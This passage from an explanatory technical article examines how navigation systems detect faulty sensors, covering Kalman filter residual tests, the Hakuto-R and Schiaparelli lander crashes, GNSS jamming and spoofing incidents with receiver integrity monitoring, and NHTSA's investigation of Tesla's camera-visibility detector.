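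| Median of three | Ignores the spikes | Uses a frozen value | Ignores the faulty vane |
| Two vanes with a 5.5-degree threshold | Detects the disagreement | Detects nothing | Switches the function off |
| Two vanes and a calculated angle | Can isolate the faulty unit | Depends on how the rule treats two against one | Can isolate the faulty vane |

Taking the median of the three readings works best against a fault in one unit, and it would have prevented the injuries on Qantas 72. But Airbus had avoided the median because of the errors that sideslip causes. If the vanes had been positioned to give three properly independent readings, Airbus might not have needed the average or the hold that came with it.

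Only the calculated angle can protect against frozen vanes, but a simple majority vote would defeat it. Two vanes frozen at 4 degrees will outvote a correct calculated value of 15, just as they outvoted vane 3. The voting rule has to give less weight to agreement between vanes, because they can share a cause of failure that doesn't affect the calculation.

A check specifically for stuck vanes would help the computer decide. The two vanes on the A320 stayed at the same angle for about 40 minutes while the aircraft climbed, descended and slowed down, which no working vane would do. The calculated angle also needs checking, because errors in the measurements used to calculate it can make it wrong. A wrong prediction can lead a computer to reject a correct sensor reading, as a lander's software did with a correct altitude.

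## Two lander crashes: a correct altitude rejected and a false rotation rate accepted

An airliner has room for duplicate sensors and can vote among their readings. A small lander may carry only one instrument for each measurement, so its computer instead compares each reading with a prediction, as in the lidar and parked van example.

In April 2023, a Japanese lander crashed on the Moon after its software rejected correct altitudes because they disagreed with its prediction. In October 2016, a European lander crashed on Mars after its software accepted a false rotation rate and used it with correct radar measurements to calculate an altitude below the ground.

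### How a Kalman filter predicts a reading

Engineers usually make the prediction with a *Kalman filter*, a procedure that keeps a running estimate of quantities such as position, velocity and attitude (the direction a craft points), and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. *Fundamentals of Kalman Filtering and Estimation* (D'Souza, 2015) lists satellite navigation receivers, lidars, cameras and inertial measurement units among the sensors that supply NASA's filters. An *inertial measurement unit* contains gyroscopes, which measure how fast a craft rotates, and accelerometers, which measure every acceleration except that of gravity. NASA has used a version called the extended Kalman filter since the Apollo missions. *Extended Kalman Filter Performance on the Artemis-1 Mission* (Sullivan and D'Souza, 2023) describes the four extended Kalman filters on NASA's Orion spacecraft.

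The filter alternates between predicting and correcting. To predict, it moves its last estimate forward using the measured accelerations, and increases the uncertainty because small errors add up. To correct, it compares the prediction with a new reading and shifts the estimate towards the reading. The shift is larger when the prediction is more uncertain relative to the sensor.

Suppose that the filter predicts an altitude of 5,000 metres with a standard deviation of 40 metres, and that a laser rangefinder with a standard deviation of 30 metres measures 5,080. The residual is

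*r* = 5,080 − 5,000 = 80 metres.

Errors in the prediction and errors in the reading both contribute to the residual. If they are independent, its expected variance *S* is the sum of the prediction's variance *P* and the sensor's variance *R*:

*S* = *P* + *R* = 40² + 30² = 2,500,

which is a standard deviation of 50 metres. The filter then moves its estimate by a fraction *P*/*S* = 0.64 of the residual, to about 5,051 metres. The new estimate has a standard deviation of only 24 metres, because the prediction and the reading together are more accurate than either alone.

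A real filter estimates many quantities, so *P* and *R* become *covariance* matrices, tables that give the variance of each quantity and how strongly the errors in one vary with the errors in another. The expected covariance of the residual is *S* = *HPH*ᵀ + *R*, where *H* converts errors in the estimated quantities into errors in the predicted reading.

### Accepting or rejecting a single reading

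Before making a correction, the filter can test whether the residual is plausible. For one reading it calculates

*d*² = *r*²/*S*,

and for several readings at once *d*² = *r*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*r*. If the prediction and the sensor are as accurate as the filter assumes, and their errors follow a normal distribution, *d*² follows a *chi-square* distribution, whose values statisticians have tabulated. With one reading, *d*² exceeds 10.8 only once in 1,000 times. An engineer who can tolerate that rate of false alarms sets the threshold at 10.8. The residual of 80 metres gives 6,400/2,500 = 2.56, so the filter accepts the reading. It would reject anything more than about 164 metres from the prediction.

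A large *d*² shows that the prediction and the reading disagree, but not which is wrong. The usual response is to discard the reading and keep the prediction.

The test also needs a realistic covariance. If the filter puts the prediction's standard deviation at 10 metres when it is really 40, *S* falls to 1,000 and the limit to 104 metres. The filter then rejects nearly 4 per cent of good readings instead of 0.1 per cent, and misses a needed correction each time. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) lists an accurate covariance first, partly because it helps the filter reject unsuitable measurements. In a foreword to *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), the engineer Robert Bishop warns that teams who do not analyse the covariance thoroughly before a flight may place too much confidence in the estimates during it. Lilly-Salkowski uses the chi-square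 statistic to check the filter for the Aqua and Aura satellites. If the covariance is realistic, the values of *d*² over many predictions should follow the expected distribution.

### Small errors that persist

A rangefinder that always reads 50 metres too high will seldom produce a residual of 164 metres, so a test of single readings may take a long time to detect it. The *cumulative-sum test* adds up small residuals instead. Dividing each residual by its expected standard deviation gives a value *z*, and after reading number *k* the sum is

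*C*(*k*) = max(0, *C*(*k* − 1) + *z*(*k*) − 0.5).

The test raises an alarm when *C* exceeds a threshold, here 5. Subtracting 0.5 at each reading pulls the sum back towards zero when the residuals are only noise. An error of one standard deviation adds 0.5 per reading on average, so the sum reaches 5 after about ten readings. A second sum with the signs reversed detects readings that are too low.

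The table compares the average delay with that of a threshold at three standard deviations. The figures are for residuals assumed to be independent and normally distributed, with checks for errors in one direction only.

| Size of the persistent error, in standard deviations | Readings until a single-reading alarm | Readings until a cumulative-sum alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 740 | 930 |
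| 0.5 | 160 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2 |

The cumulative sum detects small errors several times faster than the single-reading threshold, without raising more false alarms. The threshold is slightly faster for a large jump, so engineers may want both. *Flight-Ready Precise and Robust Carrier-Phase GNSS Navigation Software for Distributed Space Systems* (2025) proposes a "memoryless" screen for anomalous satellite navigation measurements. Such a screen needs little computing power, but it can't accumulate evidence of a small error across readings.

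A Kalman filter can also make both tests miss a persistent error. In the altitude example, a rangefinder that suddenly starts reading 50 metres too high raises the estimate by 32 metres at the first correction. The next residual is then only about 18 metres, although the sensor still reads 50 metres too high. The cumulative sum therefore works best when the prediction doesn't depend on the sensor under test.

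### Hakuto-R Mission 1: a crater rim that looked like a broken sensor

The Hakuto-R Mission 1 lander, owned by the Tokyo company ispace, started its descent from about 100 kilometres above the Moon at 00:40 Japan time on 26 April 2023 and was due to land at about 01:43 (ispace, 2023). Its computer had altitude readings from an inertial measurement unit and a laser rangefinder, and SpaceNews reports that the two readings had converged early in the descent.

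The lander then passed over the rim of Atlas Crater. The ground beneath it dropped by about 3 kilometres, so the distance measured by the rangefinder rose by the same amount. The reading was correct, but the software treated the discrepancy as a sensor failure and ignored the rangefinder's altitudes from then on. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the company had chosen this rule to protect the lander from a broken sensor.

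The rest of the descent went as planned, but at too high an altitude. When the lander's estimated altitude reached zero, it was upright and moving at less than 1 metre per second, but its true altitude was about 5 kilometres. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell and hit the ground at more than 100 metres per second. ispace attributes 3 of the 5 kilometres to the crater rim and does not explain the other 2. Drift in the inertial altitude, which the rangefinder was no longer correcting, may account for some of the remainder.

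ispace's account gives no formula or threshold for the rejection rule, but a chi-square test with invented numbers shows the logic. Let the predicted distance to the ground be 6,000 metres, with a standard deviation of 100 metres for the prediction and 20 for the rangefinder. Then

*S* = 100² + 20² = 10,400,

and the test accepts readings within about 336 metres of the prediction. Beyond the rim, the rangefinder measures 9,000 metres, so

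*d*² = 3,000²/10,400 ≈ 865,

or 80 times the threshold of 10.8. With those assumptions, random error would practically never produce such a value, and a broken rangefinder looks like the obvious explanation. But a rangefinder measures the distance to the ground, which changes when the lander moves and also when the height of the ground beneath it changes. *S* allowed for errors in the lander's motion and in the laser, and for no change in the ground.

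Waiting would have helped little. Without new readings, the filter's uncertainty grows and the test accepts larger discrepancies, but only slowly. If the vertical speed is uncertain by 1 metre per second, then after five minutes the test accepts readings within about 1,040 metres of the prediction. It would take about 15 minutes to accept a discrepancy of 3,000 metres.

#### A rule for a different landing site

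ispace originally planned to land in Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, but changed the site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129*, citing the company's briefing, that ispace chose the site inside Atlas only a month before the December 2022 launch. After the crash, ispace found that its landing simulations had not adequately covered the terrain along the new route.

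Over a plain, a sudden rise of 3 kilometres in measured altitude is strong evidence that a rangefinder has failed, but at Atlas every working rangefinder would have measured it. After the change of destination, a rejection rule that might have protected the lander at Lacus Somniorum caused the crash. SpaceNews reports that the American company Draper developed the software, but ispace took the blame because of the requirements it had set.

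### Schiaparelli: one second of false rotation

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to test its technology for landing on Mars. In *ExoMars 2016*, Tolker-Nielsen (2017) reports the findings of the inquiry board he chaired after Schiaparelli crashed on 19 October 2016.

The lander's parachute opened at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres per hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The jolt made the lander swing about 2.5 times a second, and one swing exceeded a gyroscope's limit of about 187.5 degrees per second. The inertial measurement unit flagged the measurement as *saturated*, meaning it had reached the top of its range. While the flag was set, the software treated the maximum rate as the true one.

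The software worked out the lander's attitude by *integration*, multiplying each rotation rate by the time it lasted and adding the results. Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018), in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction*, found that the saturation lasted about one second. A second at the maximum rate gives

187.5 × 1 = 187.5 degrees,

which is close to the attitude error of about 165 degrees that the inquiry reported. The lander's real movement during that second, and the rounding of its length, could account for the difference.

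The lander can't have turned that far. At 2.5 swings a second, it reversed direction every 0.2 seconds, so the flag stayed on long after the rotation had slowed. The engineers had assumed that the flag would last 15 milliseconds, which would have caused an error of only 187.5 × 0.015 = 2.8 degrees. The board concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded with an error that small. Nobody had measured the flag's duration when accepting the unit, or tested how the unit behaved in saturation after delivery.

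The gyroscope worked as built and reported that it was saturated. The saturation was a performance limitation, because the lander rotated faster than the gyroscope could measure. Computer simulations had led the engineers to expect slower swings, so they had not planned for saturation. Those simulations left out changes in the parachute's open area, which the board thought could by themselves explain the fast rotation. In a significant number of runs of NASA's more detailed model, the rotation exceeded the gyroscope's limit.

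#### From a wrong angle to a negative altitude

The swinging soon died down, and Schiaparelli descended normally under its parachute while its estimated attitude was nearly upside down. At 14:46:19 UTC, it switched on a radar altimeter, which measured the distance to the ground correctly. To convert a distance along a sloping beam into an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical. For a single downward beam and an invented distance of 4,000 metres, the false angle gives

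4,000 × cos 165° ≈ −3,860 metres.

An onboard check compared the radar with the inertial estimate, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. The check's designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from the radar. But the lander could not land without radar, so they had programmed the software to use the radar measurements anyway after five seconds.

The software combined the correct distance with the false attitude. The resulting negative altitude was below the limit for releasing the parachute, so the parachute and the rear shell separated at 14:46:49. The thrusters fired two seconds later. Their shutdown rule used the lander's energy, which for each kilogram is *gh* + *v*²/2, where *g* is 3.7 metres per second squared on Mars, *h* the altitude and *v* the speed. With *h* at −3,600 metres and a speed of, say, 70 metres per second, the energy is

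3.7 × (−3,600) + 70²/2 ≈ −10,900 joules,

far below what any lander could have on the ground. The thrusters shut down after 3 seconds instead of the planned 30, as ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports. The lander fell 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 540 kilometres per hour.

On both landers, the distance sensor was right and the computer's own estimate was wrong. The designers had prepared for the sensor to fail, so ispace's software discarded its measurements. Schiaparelli's software eventually used them, but neither system checked whether its own estimate was wrong. Schiaparelli's consistency check detected the disagreement, but the system could not isolate the faulty source and had no suitable fallback.

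### Which plausibility check would have caught Schiaparelli's error

Tolker-Nielsen recommends checks for later landers, including whether the attitude is plausible, whether the altitude is negative or has changed impossibly fast, and whether the craft appears to accelerate downwards faster than gravity allows.

The simplest check is whether the altitude is negative. It would have caught the error as soon as the software combined the radar distance with the attitude, before the lander released its parachute. But a negative altitude could come from a bad distance or a bad angle, and this check could not have identified which one to discard. A limit on how fast the altitude can change would also have detected the error without identifying its cause.

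The attitude check is more useful. Schiaparelli's radar pointed out of its underside, so an echo from the ground meant that the underside faced the ground and the lander could not be almost upside down. This check shows that the attitude estimate was wrong and leaves the radar available for the landing. The board thought the radar could even have helped replace the lost attitude by measuring the craft's tilt about two axes.

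The inquiry proposed the acceleration check for the final descent, but simple arithmetic suggests it could have worked sooner. In a steady descent, the parachute pulls upwards with an acceleration of about 3.7 metres per second squared, which balances gravity. With an attitude error of 165 degrees, the software would treat most of that pull as downward. Adding gravity gives a downward acceleration of about 7.3 metres per second squared, nearly twice that of free fall. No lander hanging from a parachute can accelerate like that, so the check could have detected the error before the computer switched on the radar.

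None of these checks could have saved the craft without a back-up mode for a doubtful attitude estimate, which Schiaparelli lacked. If it had only refused to release its parachute, it would have hit the ground without using its thrusters. The board believed that a safe landing might still have been possible with the equipment on board if the software had included such modes.

### Wider thresholds, terrain maps and second chances

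A wider threshold could have kept ispace's rangefinder in use. Adding 1,000 metres of uncertainty for unknown terrain to the example would raise the residual's standard deviation to about 1,005 metres, and the test would then accept the 3,000-metre jump. But it would also accept readings 3,000 metres too high from a broken rangefinder, and a lander that relied on them would brake far too late. On Schiaparelli, a more lenient consistency check would only have accepted the negative altitude sooner.

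A terrain map handles the crater rim more precisely, because the software can subtract the height of the ground from the lander's predicted height. Once the lander passes the rim, the software predicts a reading of 9,000 metres, and the correct reading leaves almost no residual. This requires an accurate estimate of the lander's position. If a lander moving sideways at 100 metres per second is 500 metres from its estimated position, it crosses the rim 5 seconds earlier or later than predicted, and during those seconds correct readings differ from the prediction by 3 kilometres. A map therefore works best with a rule that can readmit a sensor after a brief disagreement.

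Such a rule could compare changes as well as absolute values. Suppose the predicted distances are 6,000, 5,950 and 5,900 metres, and the rangefinder measures 9,000, 8,950 and 8,900. Each reading is 3,000 metres from its prediction, but both series fall by 50 metres at a time. A frozen or erratic rangefinder would not follow the descent so closely, but a constant offset in the electronics would produce this pattern. The software therefore needs other evidence, such as a map or a second altimeter, before using the readings again.

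NASA recommends that controllers be able to override the rejection test and to reset the covariance without changing the current estimate. It also advises keeping a backup trajectory that no measurements have altered since the start, so that the filter can restart from it. In the crater-rim example, resetting the altitude's standard deviation to 1,500 metres would reduce *d*² from 865 to about 4. The filter would then accept the next reading and move its estimate almost all the way to 9,000 metres. This would have been right at Atlas, where the reading was correct, but it would be disastrous if the rangefinder were faulty. On Mars, the lander would have to make this decision itself, because a radio signal takes minutes to arrive from Earth.

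Physical checks would have helped Schiaparelli far more than they would have helped Mission 1. When ispace's lander crossed the rim, the predicted and measured altitudes were both physically possible. The contradiction appeared only later, when the estimated altitude was zero and the lander kept descending. After one minute at 1 metre per second, it would have been 60 metres underground if the estimate had been right. A computer could then have rejected its estimate and used the rangefinder, but the lander had already used much of its fuel and was still about 5 kilometres up. A terrain map combined with a way to start using the rangefinder again would have protected Mission 1 better, while Schiaparelli needed a check on its attitude and another way to land.

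### A rangefinder that started too late

ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed on the Moon on 6 June 2025. Ujiie had said that the company had modified the software and carefully chosen the approach to the landing site, according to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*. This time the laser rangefinder did not deliver correct readings until the lander was around a kilometre above the surface, as Mehta, in *Moon Monday #228*, reports. The lander could not slow down enough in the distance that remained. At an invented speed of 60 metres per second, a lander that can slow by 1 metre per second every second needs 60²/2 = 1,800 metres to stop.

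ispace (2025) ruled out the guidance software and found no error in how the rangefinder was mounted. It concluded that the rangefinder had probably deteriorated during the flight or had never performed as well as expected. Deterioration would be a fault, while being inadequate for the task from the start would be a performance limitation. Payload lists poor reflection from the surface and the lander's high speed as other possible reasons for the delay. The supplier had discontinued the rangefinder model used on Mission 1, and this lander carried a different one.

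A residual test cannot run until a reading arrives, so no change to its threshold would have helped Resilience. A computer can easily detect missing data by measuring the time since the last valid reading, but it then needs another source of altitude. ispace decided to reconsider its choice of landing sensors and expand its testing, at an estimated cost of up to 1.5 billion yen across its next two missions.

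## False satellite positions in ships and aircraft

Resilience had no usable altitude for most of its descent. In contrast, satellite receivers on ships and aircraft near a war zone often keep supplying positions, but those positions are wrong.

A satellite receiver measures how long radio signals take to arrive from satellites more than 20,000 kilometres away, and multiplies each travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. An error of one microsecond in the receiver's clock changes every distance by 300 metres, so the receiver has to calculate its clock error as well as its three coordinates. It needs four satellites to solve for these four unknowns, whereas three would be enough if its clock were perfect. The American GPS, Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou all work this way.

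Satellite signals are so weak on arrival that a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. In *jamming*, noise drowns them out and the receiver loses its position. In *spoofing*, a transmitter imitates the satellites, and the receiver calculates a false position. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* points out that a spoofed receiver is not malfunctioning. Jamming and spoofing often occur together. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, explains in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* (2026) that jamming cuts a receiver off from the real satellites, and the receiver may then lock onto false signals when it searches again.

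The US Army apparently considers a missing position safer than a false one. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash*, Todd Humphreys says that some tests near the White Sands range involve spoofing, and that the Army surrounds these tests with powerful jammers so that the false signals do not mislead civilian aircraft. He thinks a medical plane probably flew into this jamming before it hit a mountain on 14 May 2026, killing four people. Investigators have confirmed the jamming but not the cause of the crash. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) reports that the pilots had received a warning about the jamming, and that experts think they could have landed using ground-based aids or by sight.

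### How many ships and aircraft it affects

EASA's safety bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* dates the increase in jamming and spoofing from February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Its fourth revision, issued in July, describes the incidents as increasingly severe and sophisticated (EASA, 2026). Armies mostly aim the signals at drones and missiles, but airliners and merchant ships receive them too. Some interference is accidental. *GNSS RFI*, a presentation by a Boeing engineer, lists malfunctioning transmitters and rare atmospheric events among the causes (Murphy, 2026).

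The consultancy SkAI Data Services counted 17,243 spoofed flights in the Baltic region in 2024 and 59,447 in 2025, according to El Mostrador's *La invisible guerra aérea por el control de los GPS* (2026). In the Gulf, its count rose from 99 flights in February 2026 to 5,381 in March, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. In the Bucharest region, spoofed flights rose from 984 in January 2025 to 1,407 in October, according to figures from Romania's air traffic service (Dumitrescu, 2025). The airline association IATA, cited by RTÉ, reported that interference across several regions was 193 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2023.

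The number of spoofed flights has risen unevenly. OBOZ.UA's *Цифровая ловушка* reports 27, 1,394, 806 and 1,444 on 1 August of four successive years.

UKMTO (2025), a British office that collects reports from merchant ships, recorded a significant increase in interference reports between 3 and 7 October 2025. A Georgia Tech study of 367,000 ships found 22 spoofing hot spots, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026).

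Counts of affected ships vary widely by source. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, reports that the shipping intelligence firm Windward found more than 1,100 ships disrupted in and around the Gulf on 28 February 2026 alone, while Lloyd's List Intelligence logged 655 vessels between the start of the war that day and 3 March. Boeing now collects data from aircraft to measure the fleet's exposure, using a GPS event monitor that runs in an aircraft's maintenance function and is described in *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* by Thomas, Murphy and colleagues.

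### Dan Air 402: four nautical miles off course with "high accuracy"

On the night of 1 December 2025, a Dan Air Airbus A319 was flying from London Luton to Bacău in eastern Romania. According to the airline's timeline, given in Deșteptarea's *Serious Incident Involving Dan Air Airbus A319 During Approach to Bacău*, the first signs of degraded GPS appeared at 23:32 UTC, during the cruise. At 23:45, as the aircraft descended, air traffic controllers told the crew that its radar position was about 3.5 nautical miles (6.5 kilometres) from the position on the cockpit displays. The displays still looked valid, so the crew took longer to recognise the problem.

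BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air* summarises the Romanian authorities' notification of the incident. According to that summary, fault messages for both GPS receivers appeared several times during the descent, but the navigation system indicated "HIGH ACCURACY". The aircraft ended up about 4 nautical miles to the right of the localizer, a radio beam from the ground that marks the line of the runway.

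As the crew tried to get back to the beam, the terrain warning sounded. They climbed to about 11,000 feet, asked controllers to direct them by radar and landed at 00:20, 25 minutes after the warning.

The official notification records the GPS fault messages, the distance from the beam and the terrain warning. The explanation comes from the airline, which found no permanent technical fault in its internal investigation and blamed spoofing, with crew fatigue and workload among the contributing factors. Romania's investigators opened their own inquiry.

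Either jamming or spoofing could explain the fault messages, but jamming fits the displaced position less well. An airliner can navigate for a while on its inertial units alone, which typically drift by no more than 2 nautical miles an hour. If the position was still correct at 23:32, it would have drifted by at most 0.4 nautical miles by 23:45, not 3.5. False data is therefore more likely than missing data, unless the error began before 23:32.

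The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground, so a false position can trigger a false warning or suppress a true one. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) lists flying a working aircraft into the ground among the main risks, alongside mid-air collisions and accidents on runways. In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026), Ron Hay, president of an international pilots' federation, says pilots hear false warnings so regularly that they may stop trusting them, and one pilot describes switching the warnings off. The Dan Air crew obeyed their warning, which may well have been genuine, since the BEA lists proximity to the ground among the features of the incident.

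### Suspected causes

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea on 10 May 2025. gCaptain reports that UKMTO had warned the day before of GPS interference lasting several hours, and that the ship's broadcasts included false positions far to the south. But Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the owner has not publicly confirmed spoofing as the cause. Down To Earth states as fact that spoofing caused the grounding, and describes the ship's position jumping hundreds of miles on the navigators' chart. A jump that large should be obvious, so it could explain how the crew lost track of their position, but not why they would have trusted a false one.

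The link between interference and the accident is weaker for the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn, which collided near the Strait of Hormuz on 17 June 2025. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* documents sustained interference on Front Eagle beforehand. MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports that Front Eagle's operator called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict, and that the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates blamed a misjudgement by one of the ships. An expert quoted by Lloyd's List pointed to a late turn to starboard that put Front Eagle in Adalynn's path. Faragher attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025 to interference, at a total cost of about $100 million, but the Front Eagle case shows that such attributions can be uncertain.

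Early reports can also be wrong about whether any spoofing took place. In 2025, reports said that an aircraft carrying Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had circled for an hour after losing GPS. Flightradar24 found that the flight had taken only a few minutes longer than planned and that the aircraft had broadcast no clearly anomalous positions.

### Five satellites to detect a fault, six to exclude it

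Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) looks for a faulty satellite signal by testing whether all the measured distances fit one position. The test is impossible with only four satellites, because the receiver has four measurements and four unknowns. It can therefore find a position and clock error that fit exactly, even if a measurement is wrong.

A fifth satellite provides a spare measurement. If one distance is badly wrong, no position fits all five, and the receiver can raise an alarm. But it can't identify the bad signal, because leaving out any one of the five produces a perfect fit. With six satellites, the receiver can leave out each in turn and test the remaining five. Only the group without the faulty signal fits, so the receiver excludes that signal and carries on. Two angle-of-attack vanes are enough to reveal a fault, and three are enough to isolate it, because they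 measure only one unknown.

RAIM uses residuals much as a Kalman filter does. The receiver adds up the squared residuals and divides the total by the expected variance of a single measurement. For one false alarm in 1,000 tests, the threshold is 10.8 with one spare measurement, as in the altitude example, and 13.8 with two.

The test was designed for satellites that fail independently, and as with the vanes, two such failures at once are very rare. If a receiver uses ten satellites and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that two fail in the same hour is less than 5 in a billion, so it is reasonable to assume that at most one signal is wrong. Spoofing is a common-cause failure that breaks this assumption, because one transmitter can imitate many satellites. If five of six signals are false but agree with one another, RAIM excludes the sixth, the only correct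 one.

### An error that leaves the residuals unchanged

Suppose three instruments measure a ship's distance from a lighthouse as 1,000, 1,010 and 990 metres. Their average is 1,000, and the residuals are 0, 10 and −10. If the first instrument reads 300 metres too high, the average becomes 1,100 and the residuals become 200, −90 and −110. If all three read 300 metres too high, the average becomes 1,300, but the residuals are still 0, 10 and −10.

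For satellite measurements, engineers write

*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

Here *z* lists the differences between the measured distances and those expected at a rough starting position, *x* holds the corrections to the three coordinates and the clock, and *e* holds the measurement errors. The matrix *H* describes how much each distance changes when one of the four unknowns changes. The receiver chooses the estimate *x̂* with the smallest sum of squared residuals:

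*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*z*, with residuals *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*.

If the measurements contain an added error of the form *Hc*, the estimate becomes

(*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*,

and the residuals become

*z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂* = *r*.

The estimated position has shifted by *c*, but the residuals have not changed. The added error exactly matches the change the receiver would have measured if it had moved by *c*, so no threshold on the residuals can reveal it. A random fault in one satellite will almost never produce an error of this form, but a consistent imitation of all the satellites will. An uncertainty estimate based on the same measurements also stays small, so a navigation system can indicate high accuracy when its estimated position is miles off.

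Adding satellites from a second system, such as Galileo alongside GPS, helps detect a false position if the second system's signals remain genuine, because the two sets of signals then disagree. The receiver still has to determine which set to use. If both sets are false and consistent with each other, adding satellites does not help detect the false position.

Detecting a false satellite position requires a measurement that the false signals do not affect. Let *y* = *Gx* + *e*′ be the reading from an independent instrument, where *G* describes what the instrument measures. When the satellite estimate *x̂* shifts by *c*, the residual *y* − *Gx̂* changes by −*Gc*, so it shows the error in any direction the instrument can measure. On the approach to a runway, a localizer shows a sideways error, as it did at Bacău, but an altimeter would not.

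### What independent checks detect and miss

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial cross-check | Sudden jumps and any error that grows faster than inertial drift | Slower errors, and errors that have already altered the inertial estimate |
| Signal power | Jamming and unusually strong false signals | False signals of normal strength |
| Signal direction | Supposedly separate satellites whose signals arrive from one direction | False signals from several directions |
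| Authenticated signals | Forged satellite data | Genuine signals that arrive after a deliberate delay |

Many false positions are so crude that an inertial check would catch them immediately. El Mostrador reports that in May 2026 a Royal Air Force aircraft carrying Britain's defence secretary over Estonia suddenly broadcast a position 300 kilometres away in Russia and a speed of 11 kilometres an hour. Even if the jump took ten seconds, the aircraft would have had to travel at 30 kilometres a second. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a container ship near Los Angeles whose reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots on 29 January 2026. The local harbour safety committee named a GPS test as the likely cause. A limit on speed would reject both positions.

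An error that grows gradually is harder to detect. An inertial drift of 2 nautical miles an hour is about 1 metre per second, so after ten minutes the check has to tolerate a difference of about 600 metres. That may be acceptable over the open sea but not beside a reef. After a three-hour flight, the inertial position may be off by 6 nautical miles, so the computer should compare movements since the last trusted satellite position instead of the two absolute positions. It also needs an inertial estimate that recent satellite readings have not corrected, because false readings would shift that estimate towards the false position and the two would agree.

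Power checks are easy to add because a receiver already measures signal strength. They must allow for ordinary variation, and a high reading doesn't reveal the true position. Direction checks are more specific, since real satellites are spread across the sky, but they require several antennas or one with several elements. Reflections from a ship's superstructure can cause false alarms with both checks.

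With authentication, the satellite adds a cryptographic signature to its data, and the receiver rejects data without a valid one. Galileo has offered this to the public since 2025. The signature verifies who produced the data but not the signal's travel time, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. Authentication also doesn't stop jamming, and it will take time to reach airliners. Humphreys notes that certified aircraft receivers depend heavily on a single GPS frequency, which makes them more susceptible to interference than modern receivers that use several frequencies or satellite systems. He blames a slow and conservative certification process.

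Ground beacons and radar provide a position without satellites, but they also use radio and can suffer from the same interference. Dumitrescu reports that between March and May 2025, interference near the Black Sea affected a radar and three beacons that aircraft use to measure distance. These operate at around 1 gigahertz, close to one of the satellite bands. On 19 August 2026, a French Bee Airbus A350 lost satellite navigation to jamming over the Red Sea, and its crew later found errors in the distances from ground beacons as they descended towards Réunion. They landed by sight, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A350 registered F-HMIX operated by French Bee*, and the investigation is still open.

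The crew or the computer also has to act on an independent measurement. At Bacău, the controllers' radar showed the error ten minutes before the terrain warning. If the crew had then stopped using the displayed position and asked for radar guidance, as they did after the warning, they could have lined up with the runway without GPS.

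## Tesla's detector for degraded camera visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software relies on cameras alone to find the road, other vehicles and pedestrians. It has no second source to check the cameras against, whereas the Dan Air crew could check their false position against ground radar and a radio beam. If low sun, fog or dust degrades the view, FSD has to detect this from the poor images themselves.

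Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The driver may not know that the cameras' view has degraded unless the car gives a warning. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's detector for poor visibility gives that warning in time.

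### From four crashes to 3.2 million vehicles

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. To go with the change, it developed a *degradation detection system* and sent it to new and existing cars as an update. The software is meant to recognise when the cameras' view has become too poor.

On 28 November 2023, a Model Y running FSD struck and killed Johna Story, a 71-year-old woman who had stopped on an Arizona interstate to help after an earlier accident. Carscoops reports that video from the car shows direct sunlight obscuring the road. Tesla submitted its report of the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day.

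The investigation started that October. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including the one in Arizona, and estimates that 2,410,002 vehicles had the software. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) to an engineering analysis (EA26002). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives a figure of 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, including one that killed a person and another that injured someone. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

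In 2024 the agency described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026 it had narrowed the alleged defect to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. Under the newer wording, the software would be defective if it kept operating without detecting that fog had obscured the camera's view, but the camera's inability to see through fog would not itself be the defect.

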